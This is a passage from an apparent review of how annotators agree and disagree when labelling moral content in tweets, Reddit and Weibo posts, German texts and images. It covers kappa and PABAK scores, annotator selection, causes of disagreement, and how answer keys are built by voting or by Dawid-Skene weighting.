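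### One guide, seven topics

The 35,108 tweets in the Twitter corpus are about All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, the 2016 US presidential election, #MeToo or Hurricane Sandy, or come from an earlier collection of hate speech. Hoover and colleagues wanted varied moral language, so they chose some topics associated with the left or the right and others with both or neither. After repeated training sessions, at least three of their 13 undergraduate annotators labelled each tweet.

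The guide has four steps. The annotator first decides whether the tweet has moral content and enters "non-moral" if it doesn't. Otherwise she enters the virtue or vice that fits best, adds any others that apply, and notes any problem, such as a tweet in another language. She also keeps a log of difficult cases to discuss with the other annotators.

The guide also covers how much annotators should infer about an author's intent. One of its examples is a joking threat to murder a dog for being too cute, which an annotator who takes every word literally would label as harm. But annotators who guess freely at what authors mean will often guess differently. Hoover and colleagues therefore tell them to rely mainly on explicit signals and to infer intent only when they could strongly defend the inference. This is meant to keep annotators' own cultural assumptions out of the labels.

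This table gives kappa, then PABAK, for the five vices, loyalty and the non-moral label:

| Label | All Lives Matter | Black Lives Matter | Baltimore | Election | Hate speech | #MeToo | Sandy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.20 / 0.49 | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.18 / 0.77 | 0.30 / 0.76 | 0.37 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.77 | 0.46 / 0.65 |
| Cheating | 0.25 / 0.65 | 0.49 / 0.73 | 0.27 / 0.70 | 0.41 / 0.79 | 0.16 / 0.88 | 0.36 / 0.68 | 0.42 / 0.75 |
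| Betrayal | 0.06 / 0.88 | 0.36 / 0.90 | 0.24 / 0.65 | 0.17 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.90 | 0.18 / 0.69 | 0.18 / 0.82 |
| Subversion | 0.19 / 0.88 | 0.53 / 0.89 | 0.05 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.90 | 0.08 / 0.96 | 0.17 / 0.47 | 0.24 / 0.67 |
| Degradation | 0.19 / 0.87 | 0.27 / 0.88 | 0.11 / 0.94 | 0.22 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.80 | 0.28 / 0.52 | 0.19 / 0.89 |
| Loyalty | 0.23 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.87 | 0.32 / 0.77 | 0.22 / 0.84 | 0.11 / 0.90 | 0.33 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.62 |
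| Non-moral | 0.02 / 0.16 | 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.21 / 0.34 | 0.36 / 0.49 | 0.33 / 0.62 |

The paper also has a column for the whole corpus, but every figure in it matches the Hurricane Sandy column. This is presumably a copying mistake, so the corpus has no usable overall score.

Hoover and colleagues attribute the low kappas to low base rates. That explanation fits betrayal in the All Lives Matter tweets, where only 40 of 4,424 tweets were labeled as betrayal by at least half of the annotators. The PABAK of 0.88 for betrayal mostly reflects agreement that tweets did not express it.

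But rarity can't fully explain the low agreement. Harm in the All Lives Matter tweets was more common than loyalty in the Black Lives Matter tweets (17% versus about 10%), yet its kappa was only 0.20, compared with 0.64 for loyalty. The most worrying score may be the 0.02 for "non-moral" in the All Lives Matter tweets, which applied to 39% of them. Two students deciding whether such a tweet had any moral content agreed about 58% of the time, barely better than chance.

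Kappa was higher for Black Lives Matter tweets than for All Lives Matter tweets on every label, including those not shown here. Perhaps supporters of Black Lives Matter expressed loyalty more openly, since the guide lists "solidarity" as a cue word for loyalty. But five students labelled most of the Black Lives Matter tweets and three labelled nearly all of the All Lives Matter tweets, so the difference could also come from who labelled them.

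One annotator's habits can have a large effect on agreement scores in such small teams. For authority in the hate-speech tweets, kappa was −0.10 and PABAK was 0.57, which is roughly what would result if one of three students marked a third of the tweets for authority and the other two marked almost none. This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to check against the individual labels.

The published counts for Hurricane Sandy also need checking before anyone uses them as base rates. According to these counts, a majority of annotators labelled 971 tweets (21%) as betrayal, but the agreement scores imply that students applied the label only about 6% of the time, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The counts also show no tweets for subversion, which suggests that some figures ended up in the wrong rows.

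### Training that leaves room for disagreement

Early in the project, the students discussed their disagreements and changed labels where necessary. Hoover and colleagues think such training should give annotators shared concepts and a few rules of thumb without "fabricating agreement".

They argue that no independent fact establishes whether a tweet expresses, say, loyalty. The nearest thing is a consensus among some group of people. If trained annotators don't reach one, the link between the tweet and the foundation may be weak, or may hold only in some circumstances. Training annotators until they stop disagreeing would hide this without making the tweet any clearer.

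This seems right for a tweet that supports two readings. It is less persuasive when one annotator has missed a joke or forgotten part of the guide, because more training would correct the mistake. The argument also makes it hard to tell when training has failed. A kappa of 0.06 alone doesn't show whether the tweets were ambiguous or the students never understood what counts as betrayal.

The paper doesn't give scores from before the training, which would have helped. The best evidence that instructions matter is still Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hate speech, in which a detailed guide greatly increased agreement. That guide was meant to settle as many cases as possible. Hoover and colleagues deliberately left more to the annotators' judgement, so we shouldn't expect their guide to have had such a large effect.

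### Keeping the most consistent annotators

For their Reddit corpus, Trager and colleagues started with 27 undergraduates. Over two months of training, the students attended lectures, read, discussed examples and did practice annotations. The researchers analysed how well the students agreed, then kept five, chosen for their reliability and commitment to the project. At least three of the five labelled each of the 16,123 comments.

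Selecting the annotators who agree most with the others can raise agreement without making anyone's labels more accurate. Suppose 18 of the 27 students read a comment that calls abortion policy "reprehensible" as a concern about equality, and the other nine read it as a concern about purity. Two students picked at random would agree 54% of the time. Each student in the larger group agrees with 17 of the 26 others, and each student in the smaller group agrees with eight. If many comments divide the students in the same way, the five with the highest agreement will all come from the larger group, and they will agree with each other on all of those comments.

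The nine students who saw purity in the comment may have read it just as carefully as the rest. Excluding them removes the evidence that a third of the original group read the comment differently. The higher agreement score comes from five people chosen partly because their answers were similar, so it overestimates how well five other trained students would agree.

Selection is useful for removing people who click at random, since they agree with nobody, but there are ways to find them that don't penalise unusual opinions. In the human study for *MoralCLIP*, researchers excluded one of twelve annotators because their answers hardly varied. This check doesn't require annotators to agree with the majority, though it could still exclude someone who sincerely found the images morally neutral.

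Trager and colleagues trained and selected their annotators, but they still describe most of their kappas as low and their PABAK scores as medium to high. The labels were rare, with at least half of the annotators finding purity in 2% of comments, loyalty in 4% and care in 13%. The researchers had already tried to find more moral comments by taking half of their sample from those worded most like the vocabulary of the moral foundations.

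Comparing these scores with the Twitter ones can't show whether selection worked, because too much else changed. Reddit comments can be much longer, fairness had become two categories, and the guide gave different advice about inference. Trager and colleagues warn against unfounded speculation, but they also tell annotators that people often express moral concerns without moral vocabulary. Their example is a sports fan who vows to support the team whatever the score, which counts as loyalty. For social media, they ask annotators to infer as much as possible from the available context and to record low confidence when unsure. This probably captures more of what people mean, but it gives annotators more chances to disagree.

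### Agreement after discussion

*The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reused much of the Twitter guide for 25,671 Chinese posts on Weibo. Three trained undergraduates labelled every post. Kappa ranged from 0.45 for posts about people's livelihoods to 0.92 for posts about protecting animals, so even the lowest score was higher than most scores for tweets.

Part of the reason may be that the researchers and annotators discussed posts whose labels differed until they reached a consensus. Cao and colleagues don't say whether they calculated kappa before or after these discussions. They also kept only the most prominent labels for each post, against the advice of the guide they reused.

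Agreement depends heavily on whether it is measured before or after annotators discuss their disagreements. If two annotators agree on 70 of 100 posts, then discuss the other 30 and settle 25 of them, they now agree on 95. A third annotator who missed the discussion might still agree with either of them on only about 70. If the pair wrote their decisions into the guide, the third annotator would probably do somewhat better, but researchers would need to test this on new posts that nobody had discussed.

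Discussion seems most useful before the main work begins. For *The Moralization Corpus*, a German dataset of 11,503 passages, six annotators first practised on 200 passages. The researchers used the annotators' disagreements to find unclear categories, then added examples and special rules to the manual. People who weren't part of the discussions can therefore learn from them by reading the manual.

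### Do experts see more, or share a habit?

Annotators for *The Moralization Corpus* look for passages that use a moral value to support a demand, such as a call to stop eating meat because animals suffer. The demand can be implicit, as when a writer complains that women earn less than men even though the constitution guarantees equality. A neutral description of research on child poverty doesn't count, even though the subject is morally serious.

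Two annotators with a background in linguistics first classified each passage using a checklist. Their kappa was 0.71, and an expert settled their disagreements. Three experts later reread the test-set passages previously classed as neutral and found 278 more moralizations, a large correction for a set of only 1,584 passages. The first two annotators had agreed fairly well but missed many of the cases that the experts wanted to include.

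The researchers also compared annotators with different amounts of experience. Five annotators received the same detailed instructions and labelled the same 150 passages. The three experts were the project's leader, who had worked on it for over two years, and two doctoral researchers with more than a year's experience. The other two were student assistants with a few months' experience. The students marked 23% to 24% of the passages as moralizing, and the experts marked 38% on average. The experts also agreed with each other more than the students did.

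The paper's explanation is that the project defines moralizing more broadly than people usually do, and that people learn to apply this definition with experience. This is plausible because an implicit demand is easy to miss. If the explanation is right, the experts were more accurate by the project's definition.

But people who have spent a year settling hard cases together may also pick up habits that aren't in the instructions. For example, they might come to treat any indignant complaint about politicians as an implicit demand. They would then mark more passages and agree with each other more often, whether or not the definition supports that reading.

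The existing labels give some reason to doubt that experience simply makes annotators more accurate. The researchers chose the 150 passages so that 73 (49%) were labeled as moralizing in the corpus, but the experts marked only about 57 on average. If long experience taught people to apply the definition correctly, the experts should come closer to the labels their own project had produced. Perhaps the corpus labels too many borderline cases as moralizing, because the people who reread the neutral passages were looking for moralizations that others had missed.

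The comparison was also very small. Three experts make three pairs and two students make only one, so one unusual student could account for the difference in agreement. All five annotators gave the same answer on 91 passages, 72 of which they considered neutral.

A better test would be to train a second group from the written manual, without any contact with the first. If the new group marked the same passages as the experts, the definition would explain the experts' agreement. If its members agreed with each other but marked different passages from the experts, each group would seem to have developed its own habits. Researchers who want to know which passages ordinary readers find moralizing might still do better with people who have never seen the manual.

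### The same annotators, asked different questions

Low agreement can result from a difficult question rather than careless annotators. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) provides a clear example because the same three people answered several questions about the same 100 everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a teacher discovers that a colleague and close friend is bullying students, and can either stay silent or report it.

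Annotators recorded which option was better for a particular person in the story, here the friend, regardless of what was morally right. They also noted whether the text described that person in positive, negative or neutral words. They chose what should be done twice, first after reading only the dilemma and again after reading a bad consequence of each option.

| Question | Raw agreement between pairs | Fleiss' kappa |
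|---|---|---|
| Which option benefits the person? | 94–98% | 0.92 |
| Is the person described as good, bad or neutral? | 83–89% | 0.71 |
| What should be done, before reading the consequences? | 65–68% | 0.32 |
| What should be done, after reading them? | 66–69% | 0.36 |

These annotators could clearly read carefully and follow instructions. Silence plainly benefits the bullying friend, and people who disagree about the teacher's duty can still agree on that. Shafiei and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on decisions to many of the dilemmas being morally ambiguous.

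Reading about the consequences made almost no difference. This suggests that imagining different outcomes wasn't the main reason the annotators disagreed, although having already answered once may have made them reluctant to change their minds. A fairer test would compare annotators who read about the consequences with a separate group who didn't.

More training could probably raise the 0.71, because that figure depends on annotators reading the description in the same way. It is much less clear that training should raise the 0.32. To get annotators to agree on what the teacher should do, the researchers would have to tell them how to weigh friendship against the students' welfare, and the labels would then record the researchers' view.

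Images may come without any text to explain what is happening. For *MoralCLIP*, annotators labeled 200 images in four batches of 50, with three people per batch. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.417 for care, 0.397 for purity, 0.293 for loyalty, 0.217 for authority and 0.184 for fairness.

The paper suggests that agreement is highest for care because it is a nearly universal concern, while fairness and authority vary more between cultures. The score for purity doesn't fit this explanation well, since purity also varies a lot between cultures and ideologies. A simpler explanation is that some concerns are easier to see in a picture, which can show a wound, a hug or something filthy but rarely shows who deserved what. The estimates for fairness and purity are very uncertain (±0.145 and ±0.190), so the exact order may not be reliable.

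Fairness had the lowest alpha, yet annotators reached a consensus on it for 94.6% of the images, the highest share for any foundation. Most of the images probably had nothing to do with fairness, which made them easy to agree on. The low alpha suggests that annotators often disagreed about the few that might be relevant.

### Which scores can be compared?

The base rates below are the share of items to which the researchers' final labels say the category applies.

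| Study | Annotators | Task | Score | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoover and colleagues | Trained students, usually five per tweet | Loyalty in Black Lives Matter tweets | Kappa 0.64, PABAK 0.87 | 10% |
| Hoover and colleagues | Trained students, usually three per tweet | Betrayal in All Lives Matter tweets | Kappa 0.06, PABAK 0.88 | 1% |
| Trager and colleagues | Five students selected from 27, at least three per comment | Six foundations in Reddit comments | Mostly low kappa, medium to high PABAK | 2% (purity) to 13% (care) |
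| Cao and colleagues | Three trained students | Moral labels for Weibo posts, by topic | Kappa 0.45 to 0.92 | 45% have a moral label |
| *The Moralization Corpus* | Two annotators with a background in linguistics | Does the passage moralize? | Kappa 0.71 | 21% |
| *MoralCLIP* | Three per batch, one of twelve excluded | Five foundations in images | Alpha 0.184 to 0.417 | Not given |
| Shafiei and colleagues | Three | Which option benefits the person? | Kappa 0.92 | Not given |
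| Shafiei and colleagues | The same three | What should be done? | Kappa 0.32 to 0.36 | Not given |

The two rows for the dilemmas are the safest to compare, because the annotators and the dilemmas were the same and only the question changed. The two Twitter rows share a guide and a pool of students but differ in topic, label, base rate and team. They show how widely scores vary within one project, but not which of those differences was responsible.

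The scores in the remaining rows can't be ranked against each other. The 0.71 for German passages doesn't show that linguists are better annotators than the students who chose among ten virtues and vices, because it comes from a single yes-or-no question and the first annotators missed cases that experts later added. The Reddit scores come from people selected partly for agreeing. The Weibo scores may include agreement reached through discussion, and until that is clear, they aren't good evidence that the guide works better in Chinese than in English.

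## Why do annotators disagree?

Suppose one student labels a tweet "betrayal" and another labels it "non-moral". One of them may have clicked the wrong box, the tweet may be unclear, or the students may disagree about what friends owe each other. More training would probably fix a misunderstanding of the annotation guide, but it wouldn't supply facts that the tweet leaves out.

### Slips and inattention

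Some labels look like mistakes. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the Twitter corpus, the chant "no justice, no peace", which annotators labelled as degradation and non-moral. Mokhberian and colleagues think neither label fits. They are probably right about degradation, but "non-moral" is less clearly a mistake, since an annotator might have read the chant as a familiar slogan that someone was just repeating.

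Researchers often look for careless annotators by including items with obvious answers. For D3CODE, the dataset of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries, Davani and colleagues mixed five plainly inoffensive comments into each person's batch and removed anyone who got one wrong. This catches most people who click at random, but not someone who calls everything inoffensive without reading it, because all five comments have the same correct answer.

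Working conditions may matter too. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators chose when to label the sentiment of tweets. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that they all labelled within a minute of each other, and 33 points lower for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Most of the long gaps came late in the project, when the annotators were under academic pressure and may have been less careful. But people who label the same tweet within a minute may be sitting together, so 0.98 isn't a realistic target for annotators who work alone.

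### What the text leaves out

Even careful annotators may have to guess what an author meant. One message, which Hoover and colleagues also use as an example in the Twitter guide, calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible". Two annotators who understand the categories in the same way, and even share a view of abortion, can label it differently because one imagines that a secular liberal wrote it and the other imagines a conservative Christian. The author's other tweets would often show which reading is correct.

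Missing context can also push everyone's labels in the same direction. Annotators who see online comments without the surrounding conversation are more likely to label them as not hate speech, especially when the comments incite violence. For example, "Someone should pay him a visit" sounds friendly to an annotator who hasn't seen the threat it replies to.

Pictures can also leave out information that affects how people judge them. In *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 annotators rated the harmfulness of AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt, and left 5,372 optional comments explaining their ratings. One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Annotators most often chose violence as the reason for harm (28 times), while four said the image wasn't harmful. Several annotators pointed out that anyone who hadn't read the prompt would mistake the paint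 for blood.

Annotators also guessed at intentions, and some judged what the prompt's author had wanted, although the instructions emphasised the image. One person dismissed a man's distorted face as a harmless flaw, while another took the distortion in a different image as a sign of pain. The comments can't show how common such guesses were, because annotators commented on only 16.8% of the images they rated and a third of the annotators never commented.

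### When several labels fit

Several causes of disagreement can combine, as in a tweet about Freddie Gray, who died after his arrest by Baltimore police. The tweet says that the police beat him, that he needed spinal surgery, that he was unarmed and that he died. Mokhberian and colleagues report that the labels harm, cheating, betrayal and non-moral were each chosen by two annotators, and authority and subversion by one each.

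They attribute the disagreement to the tweet containing several kinds of moral concern. This explains the mix of harm and cheating labels, since beating an unarmed man both injures him and treats him unjustly. It doesn't explain the "non-moral" label, which is incompatible with the others. The tweet lists facts without openly condemning anyone, so the annotators who chose "non-moral" may have been following the guide's advice to rely on explicit signals. Allowing more than one label per tweet would let annotators record both harm and cheating, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement over whether the tweet is non-moral.

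### Different moral outlooks

People who read a text the same way can still judge it differently because they care about different things. Davani, Díaz and colleagues studied this in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), using the D3CODE ratings. They recruited at least 500 people from each of eight regions: the Arab world, the Indian cultural sphere, Latin America, North America, Oceania, East Asia and Vietnam, sub-Saharan Africa, and Western Europe. Each person rated 40 English comments on a five-point scale, and at least three people from every region rated each comment.

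Participants then completed the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It has 36 statements, such as "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard", and gives each person a score from 1 to 5 on each of the six revised foundations.

Davani and colleagues found that average offensiveness ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the East Asian group to 1.19 in the Arab countries. These differences remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender or socio-economic status. Yet region explained only 0.7% of the variance in ratings and country 2.9%, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%. The researchers conclude that moral values matter far more than geography.

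That conclusion seems too strong, because the 39.5% covers everything that makes one person's ratings differ from another's, including tolerance for swearing and habits in using a five-point scale. To isolate moral values, the researchers compared each person's scores with the average for their country. A person one point above the average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the difference was 0.05 points.

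These effects are small. Even if care scores within a country had a standard deviation of one point, an effect of 0.14 would account for only about 1% of the variance in ratings. The gap between the highest and lowest regions, 0.39 points, is as large as the expected gap between two people almost three points apart on care. The average care score of a person's country had a larger coefficient, 0.27, but with only 21 countries the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. The study is good evidence that people within a country differ a lot and that concern for others is related to those differences, but it leaves most of the variation between individuals unexplained.

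The D3CODE paper compares values with geography more directly. Davani and colleagues sorted the annotators into six clusters with similar moral scores. For each cluster and each of eight regions, they divided the agreement among members by the agreement between members and everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The highest ratio of any group, 1.46, came from a cluster whose members scored low on purity. Even in that cluster, members' agreement with each other was only 0.18, partly because the researchers had chosen half of the comments for being divisive. Regions were more distinct overall, since seven of the eight had ratios above 1, while the other five moral clusters ranged from 0.75 to 1.05.

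This evidence probably applies to moral violations best when annotators give their own verdict on hurtful speech, which is both offensive and arguably wrong. It applies less well to theft or broken promises, which people with different moral priorities may condemn equally. It is least relevant to labelling the concerns an author expresses, because annotators doing that are supposed to set their own views aside.

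D3CODE included about 500 comments chosen for their moral language, and annotators disagreed about them less than about any other kind. The average spread of ratings was 0.31, compared with 0.47 for comments that mentioned religion, gender or sexual orientation. But participants rated how offensive the comments were, and many comments with moral language may have been polite, so the low disagreement doesn't show that moral content is easy to judge.

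### Moral profiles and "canceling"

In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) asked a question closer to moral acceptability. They studied canceling, in which people publicly shame celebrities for perceived wrongdoing and try to exclude them from public life. Their 57 volunteers, who were students, activists and AI researchers, labelled 2,094 YouTube comments about six celebrities. They recorded whether each comment attacked or defended the celebrity and rated how unacceptable it was from 1 to 4. Agreement was higher on whether a comment attacked or defended the celebrity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50) than on how unacceptable it was (0.22).

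Lo and colleagues found no significant relationship between the volunteers' moral foundations and their gender, age or type of participant. People in the same demographic group often had very different moral profiles, so the researchers grouped the volunteers by profile instead. This produced a cluster of 41 people and a cluster of 16 who gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity.

The two clusters had the same average unacceptability rating, 2.03. They differed only in how they rated comments about particular celebrities. The smaller cluster was stricter about comments on Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 versus 2.05) and more lenient about those on Andrew Tate (1.66 versus 1.78). Comparing only the overall averages would have suggested that moral outlook made no difference.

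Lo and colleagues say that morality drove disagreement more than gender did for particular celebrities. The ratings don't clearly support this. The largest gap between the moral clusters was 0.22, but women and men differed by 0.24 on comments about Halle Bailey and by 0.11 overall. Volunteers also read different samples of comments, so differences between the comments may explain some of these gaps. With only 16 people in the smaller cluster, a few unusually strict volunteers could have a large effect.

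The answers to the first question are more worrying for moral annotation, because that question was about what the commenter intended, not whether the annotator approved. The smaller cluster labelled 21% of the comments about J.K. Rowling as attacks on her, and the larger cluster 13%. If the difference is real, annotators' moral outlook can affect even how they interpret a text.

The mostly liberal students who labelled the Twitter corpus could have had the same problem with purity. On a scale from 0 to 5, they averaged 1.46 on that foundation, compared with 3.67 on care.

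The image study does little to explain why annotators disagree. Wang and colleagues used a language model to find moral concerns in annotators' comments, and tested whether annotators disagreed more about images that prompted such comments. They write that concerns about care and purity went with lower agreement, but their reported coefficients are positive (0.04 for each), which would normally mean slightly higher agreement. The effect is tiny, and its direction is unclear.

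### Finding errors in finished labels

Mokhberian and colleagues propose two measures for finding doubtful labels without asking annotators anything more. The first is entropy, which measures how widely the labels for one text are spread:

H = −Σ P(k) log₂ P(k)

P(k) is the share of the text's labels that are label k. Entropy is 0 if everyone chooses the same single label, and it rises as the labels spread more evenly over more categories. The Freddie Gray tweet received ten labels. Four categories each have a share of 0.2 and two each have a share of 0.1, so its entropy is about 2.5 bits. The maximum with eleven categories is about 3.5 bits.

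Entropy can be misleading when annotators may choose several labels, because it is calculated from the number of labels rather than the number of people. If three annotators all choose both betrayal and harm, each label makes up half of the total and the entropy is 1 bit, although the annotators agree completely. The entropy is also 1 bit if two annotators choose only betrayal and two choose only harm. If only one annotator labels a text and chooses one label, the entropy is 0, even if the label is wrong.

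The second measure, the silhouette coefficient, tests one annotator's label at a time. A language model first turns every text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. For a given label on a given text, let *a* be the text's average distance from other texts with that label. Let *b* be its average distance from the texts under whichever other label is closest. Then:

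s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Suppose an annotator labels "My brother sold Grandma's ring" as degradation. If the text's average distance is 1.2 from other degradation texts and 0.9 from betrayal texts, the coefficient is (0.9 − 1.2) / 1.2 = −0.25. The negative score suggests that the label doesn't fit. If a second annotator labeled the same text as betrayal, researchers can keep that label and drop the first.

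The silhouette coefficient can detect when an annotator labels differently from most others, but it can't show whether that annotator is wrong. If most annotators mark "degradation" whenever they see the word "disgusting", someone who correctly treats disgust at nurses' low pay as a complaint about fairness could get a low score.

Mokhberian and colleagues tested both measures on tweets, Reddit comments and news articles. Removing the labels with the lowest silhouette scores improved a classifier's predictions on all three datasets. Removing the texts with the highest entropy clearly helped only on the tweets. Removing the same amount of data at random didn't help on any of the three.

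However, the researchers removed the doubtful data before they split each dataset into training and test sets, so the test became easier too. The improvement doesn't show that the classifier got better at difficult texts or that the deleted labels were mistakes. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that such filtering could remove the views of particular groups, and suggest balancing the deletions between the groups.

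Whether a label is an error also depends on the task. Another of their examples is a tweet by someone delighted that six officers have been arrested over Freddie Gray's death. They say its labels depend on whether annotators support the police. Letting that support affect the label would be legitimate in a project that collects annotators' own views, but an error under the Twitter guide, where annotators label only what the tweet's author expresses.

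Annotators' reasons are better evidence of why they disagree than their labels alone. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues define an error as a label given for an invalid reason, and treat different labels with valid reasons as legitimate variation. Their annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, explained their labels, and then judged in a second round whether the explanations made sense. With moral labels, it would be harder to judge the explanations without judging whose morality is right. A judge could safely reject "he threw the letters away" as a misreading of the flatmate's story, but not "letters aren't that private", because that is a moral opinion.

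### Asking the same person twice

Annotators also disagree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 crowdworkers labelled the same items twice, two weeks apart. The study used four tasks, none specifically about morality, each with 50 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. People repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while two different people agreed 66.7% of the time. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran) reports an earlier experiment on hate speech, in which people repeated 74.5% of their labels over a similar period.

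A person's moral judgements can also change over time. When people judge the same life-and-death dilemmas again about a week later, they change roughly half of their ratings on a seven-point scale. About 14% of ratings move from one side of the scale to the other. People who say they changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas account for only about a sixth of the changes.

Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgements about dilemmas over whether to sacrifice one person to save several were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality, although such dilemmas might seem unusually hard to judge consistently. Labels for a plain case of theft would presumably change less.

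This inconsistency limits how far different people can agree. Suppose an annotator is slightly unsure whether reading a flatmate's letters was wrong, and would say "yes" 85% of the time. If she answers twice, her answers will match 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). A second annotator with the same tendency would also match her 74.5% of the time, so the two would disagree about a quarter of the time despite having no difference of opinion.

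If the second annotator would say "yes" on only 60% of occasions, they agree less often. In general, if two annotators would say "yes" with probabilities p and q:

average agreement with oneself − agreement with each other = (p − q)²

The right-hand side can't be negative, so on average two people can't agree with each other more than they agree with themselves. Here, the annotators agree with themselves 63.25% of the time on average, and with each other 57% of the time. The gap of 6.25 points is 0.25² and comes from their difference in outlook. The other 36.75 points of disagreement would remain even if each annotator were paired with a copy of herself.

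In the offensive-language task in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, different annotators disagreed 31.7% of the time, and annotators disagreed with their own earlier labels 25.6% of the time. If each annotator's inconsistencies were independent of the others', about four-fifths of the disagreement between annotators would have occurred even without any lasting difference between them. The experiment was small and used hard items, so this result may not be typical, but it is a strong reason not to treat every disagreement as a difference in values.

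The limit can fail if annotators change together. For example, if a scandal makes everyone stricter between the two rounds, they will disagree with their earlier labels while still agreeing with each other. Annotators may also repeat first answers they remember, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

In principle, comparing both kinds of agreement could help to identify the cause of a disagreement. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest this interpretation:

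| | Different people mostly disagree | Different people mostly agree |
|---|---|---|
| **People repeat their own labels** | Different points of view | A straightforward item |
| **People change their own labels** | An unclear or difficult item, or careless work | Shared errors, or a change in values |

Their own test did not confirm the scheme. Two experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but they often disagreed (kappa 0.02 to 0.47). The experts' final categories had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement. The scheme may still be sound, since the experts' categories were a poor standard for testing it, but researchers can't yet rely on it to explain why people disagree about a particular item.

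Self-consistency may be more useful for judging annotators than for judging items. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues propose using it to estimate the quality of a person's work, because sincere annotators may disagree with the majority. Someone who always treats a broken promise as a betrayal could then stay on a project even if nobody else agrees with her. This method wouldn't catch a person who consistently misunderstands the guide. Few projects could check self-consistency at all, since Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported it in an archive of more than 80,000 on language technology.

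## How is an answer key made, and how often is it wrong?

Researchers often can't tell why annotators disagreed about an item, but to score a model they usually need a single label for it. They can count votes, drop the items that divide annotators, ask a senior annotator to decide, or write the answer first and have others confirm it. They can also use a statistical model that gives some annotators more weight than others. Even a small choice, such as how to handle ties, can change a large share of the labels.

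### Votes and ties

Majority voting works well if annotators make independent mistakes. If each annotator labels a post correctly 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three annotators and 94.2% of the time with five. This advantage disappears if they all make the same mistake, such as taking a sarcastic post literally.

An even number of annotators can tie. Hoover and colleagues give a tweet a label if at least 50% of its annotators chose it, so two students out of four are enough. Ties were common in the five topics where more than one label in the key came from an even number of annotators:

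| Topic | Moral labels from an even number of annotators | Share of these that were ties | Ties as a share of all moral labels for the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 162 | 52.2% | 3% |
| Baltimore | 311 | 70.1% | 9% |
| Black Lives Matter | 349 | 53.6% | 4% |
| Election | 2,979 | 60.7% | 53% |
| #MeToo | 2,533 | 62.7% | 33% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. Requiring more than half of the annotators to agree would have removed over half of the moral labels on the election tweets.

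The 50% rule also makes a tweet more likely to get a label if it has four annotators. Suppose each annotator has a 30% chance of marking a tweet for loyalty. The tweet gets the label 22% of the time with three annotators, 35% with four and 16% with five. Most election tweets had four annotators and nearly all of the All Lives Matter tweets had three, so the number of annotators affects any comparison of how often a concern comes up in the two topics.

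Ties can produce contradictory labels. If two students choose loyalty and two choose non-moral, both labels reach 50%, so the tweet gets both. Researchers could avoid this by asking a fifth person or leaving the tweet out. Counting ties as positive makes sense for someone searching for possible violations who will reread them all, but it would be a bad rule for a filter that deletes posts.

### Asking a senior annotator

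A senior annotator who settles disagreements can reread the item and notice that someone missed a joke, which counting votes wouldn't reveal. But one person then decides all the hardest items. In the invented record about the flatmate's letters, the senior annotator chose betrayal over harm, but another could just as reasonably have chosen harm.

Researchers can find out how much this matters by asking a second senior annotator to settle a sample of the same items without seeing the first one's decisions. If the two often disagree, the key for those items mostly records one person's preferences, however experienced that person is.

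### Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method for combining answers from people who make different kinds of errors. It gives more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and it estimates their reliability from the labels themselves, without a key. For a question with two answers, "violation" and "no violation", it works like this:

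1. Give each item a provisional probability of being a violation, equal to the share of its annotators who called it one.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common violations are, how often each annotator recognises a violation, and how often she sees one where there is none. An item with a probability of 2/3 counts as two-thirds of a violation and one-third of a non-violation.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability for each item.
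4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, then give each item its more probable label.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(k | labels) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(l₁ | k) × θ₂(l₂ | k) × …

Here k is a possible true label and π(k) is its estimated base rate. The term θ₁(l₁ | k) is the probability that the first annotator would give the label she gave, l₁, if the true label were k. The other θ terms are the corresponding probabilities for the other annotators. The results for the two possible labels are then scaled so that they add up to 1.

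Suppose half of all items are violations. Anna recognises 90% of violations and wrongly marks 10% of other items as violations. Ben and Carla each recognise 60% and wrongly mark 40%. Now suppose Ben and Carla call an item a violation and Anna doesn't. The probability of getting these three answers on an item that is a violation is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018, and on an item that isn't, 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072. The probability that this item is a violation is therefore 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.072), or 20%, so Anna's answer goes into the key although Ben and Carla outvoted her.

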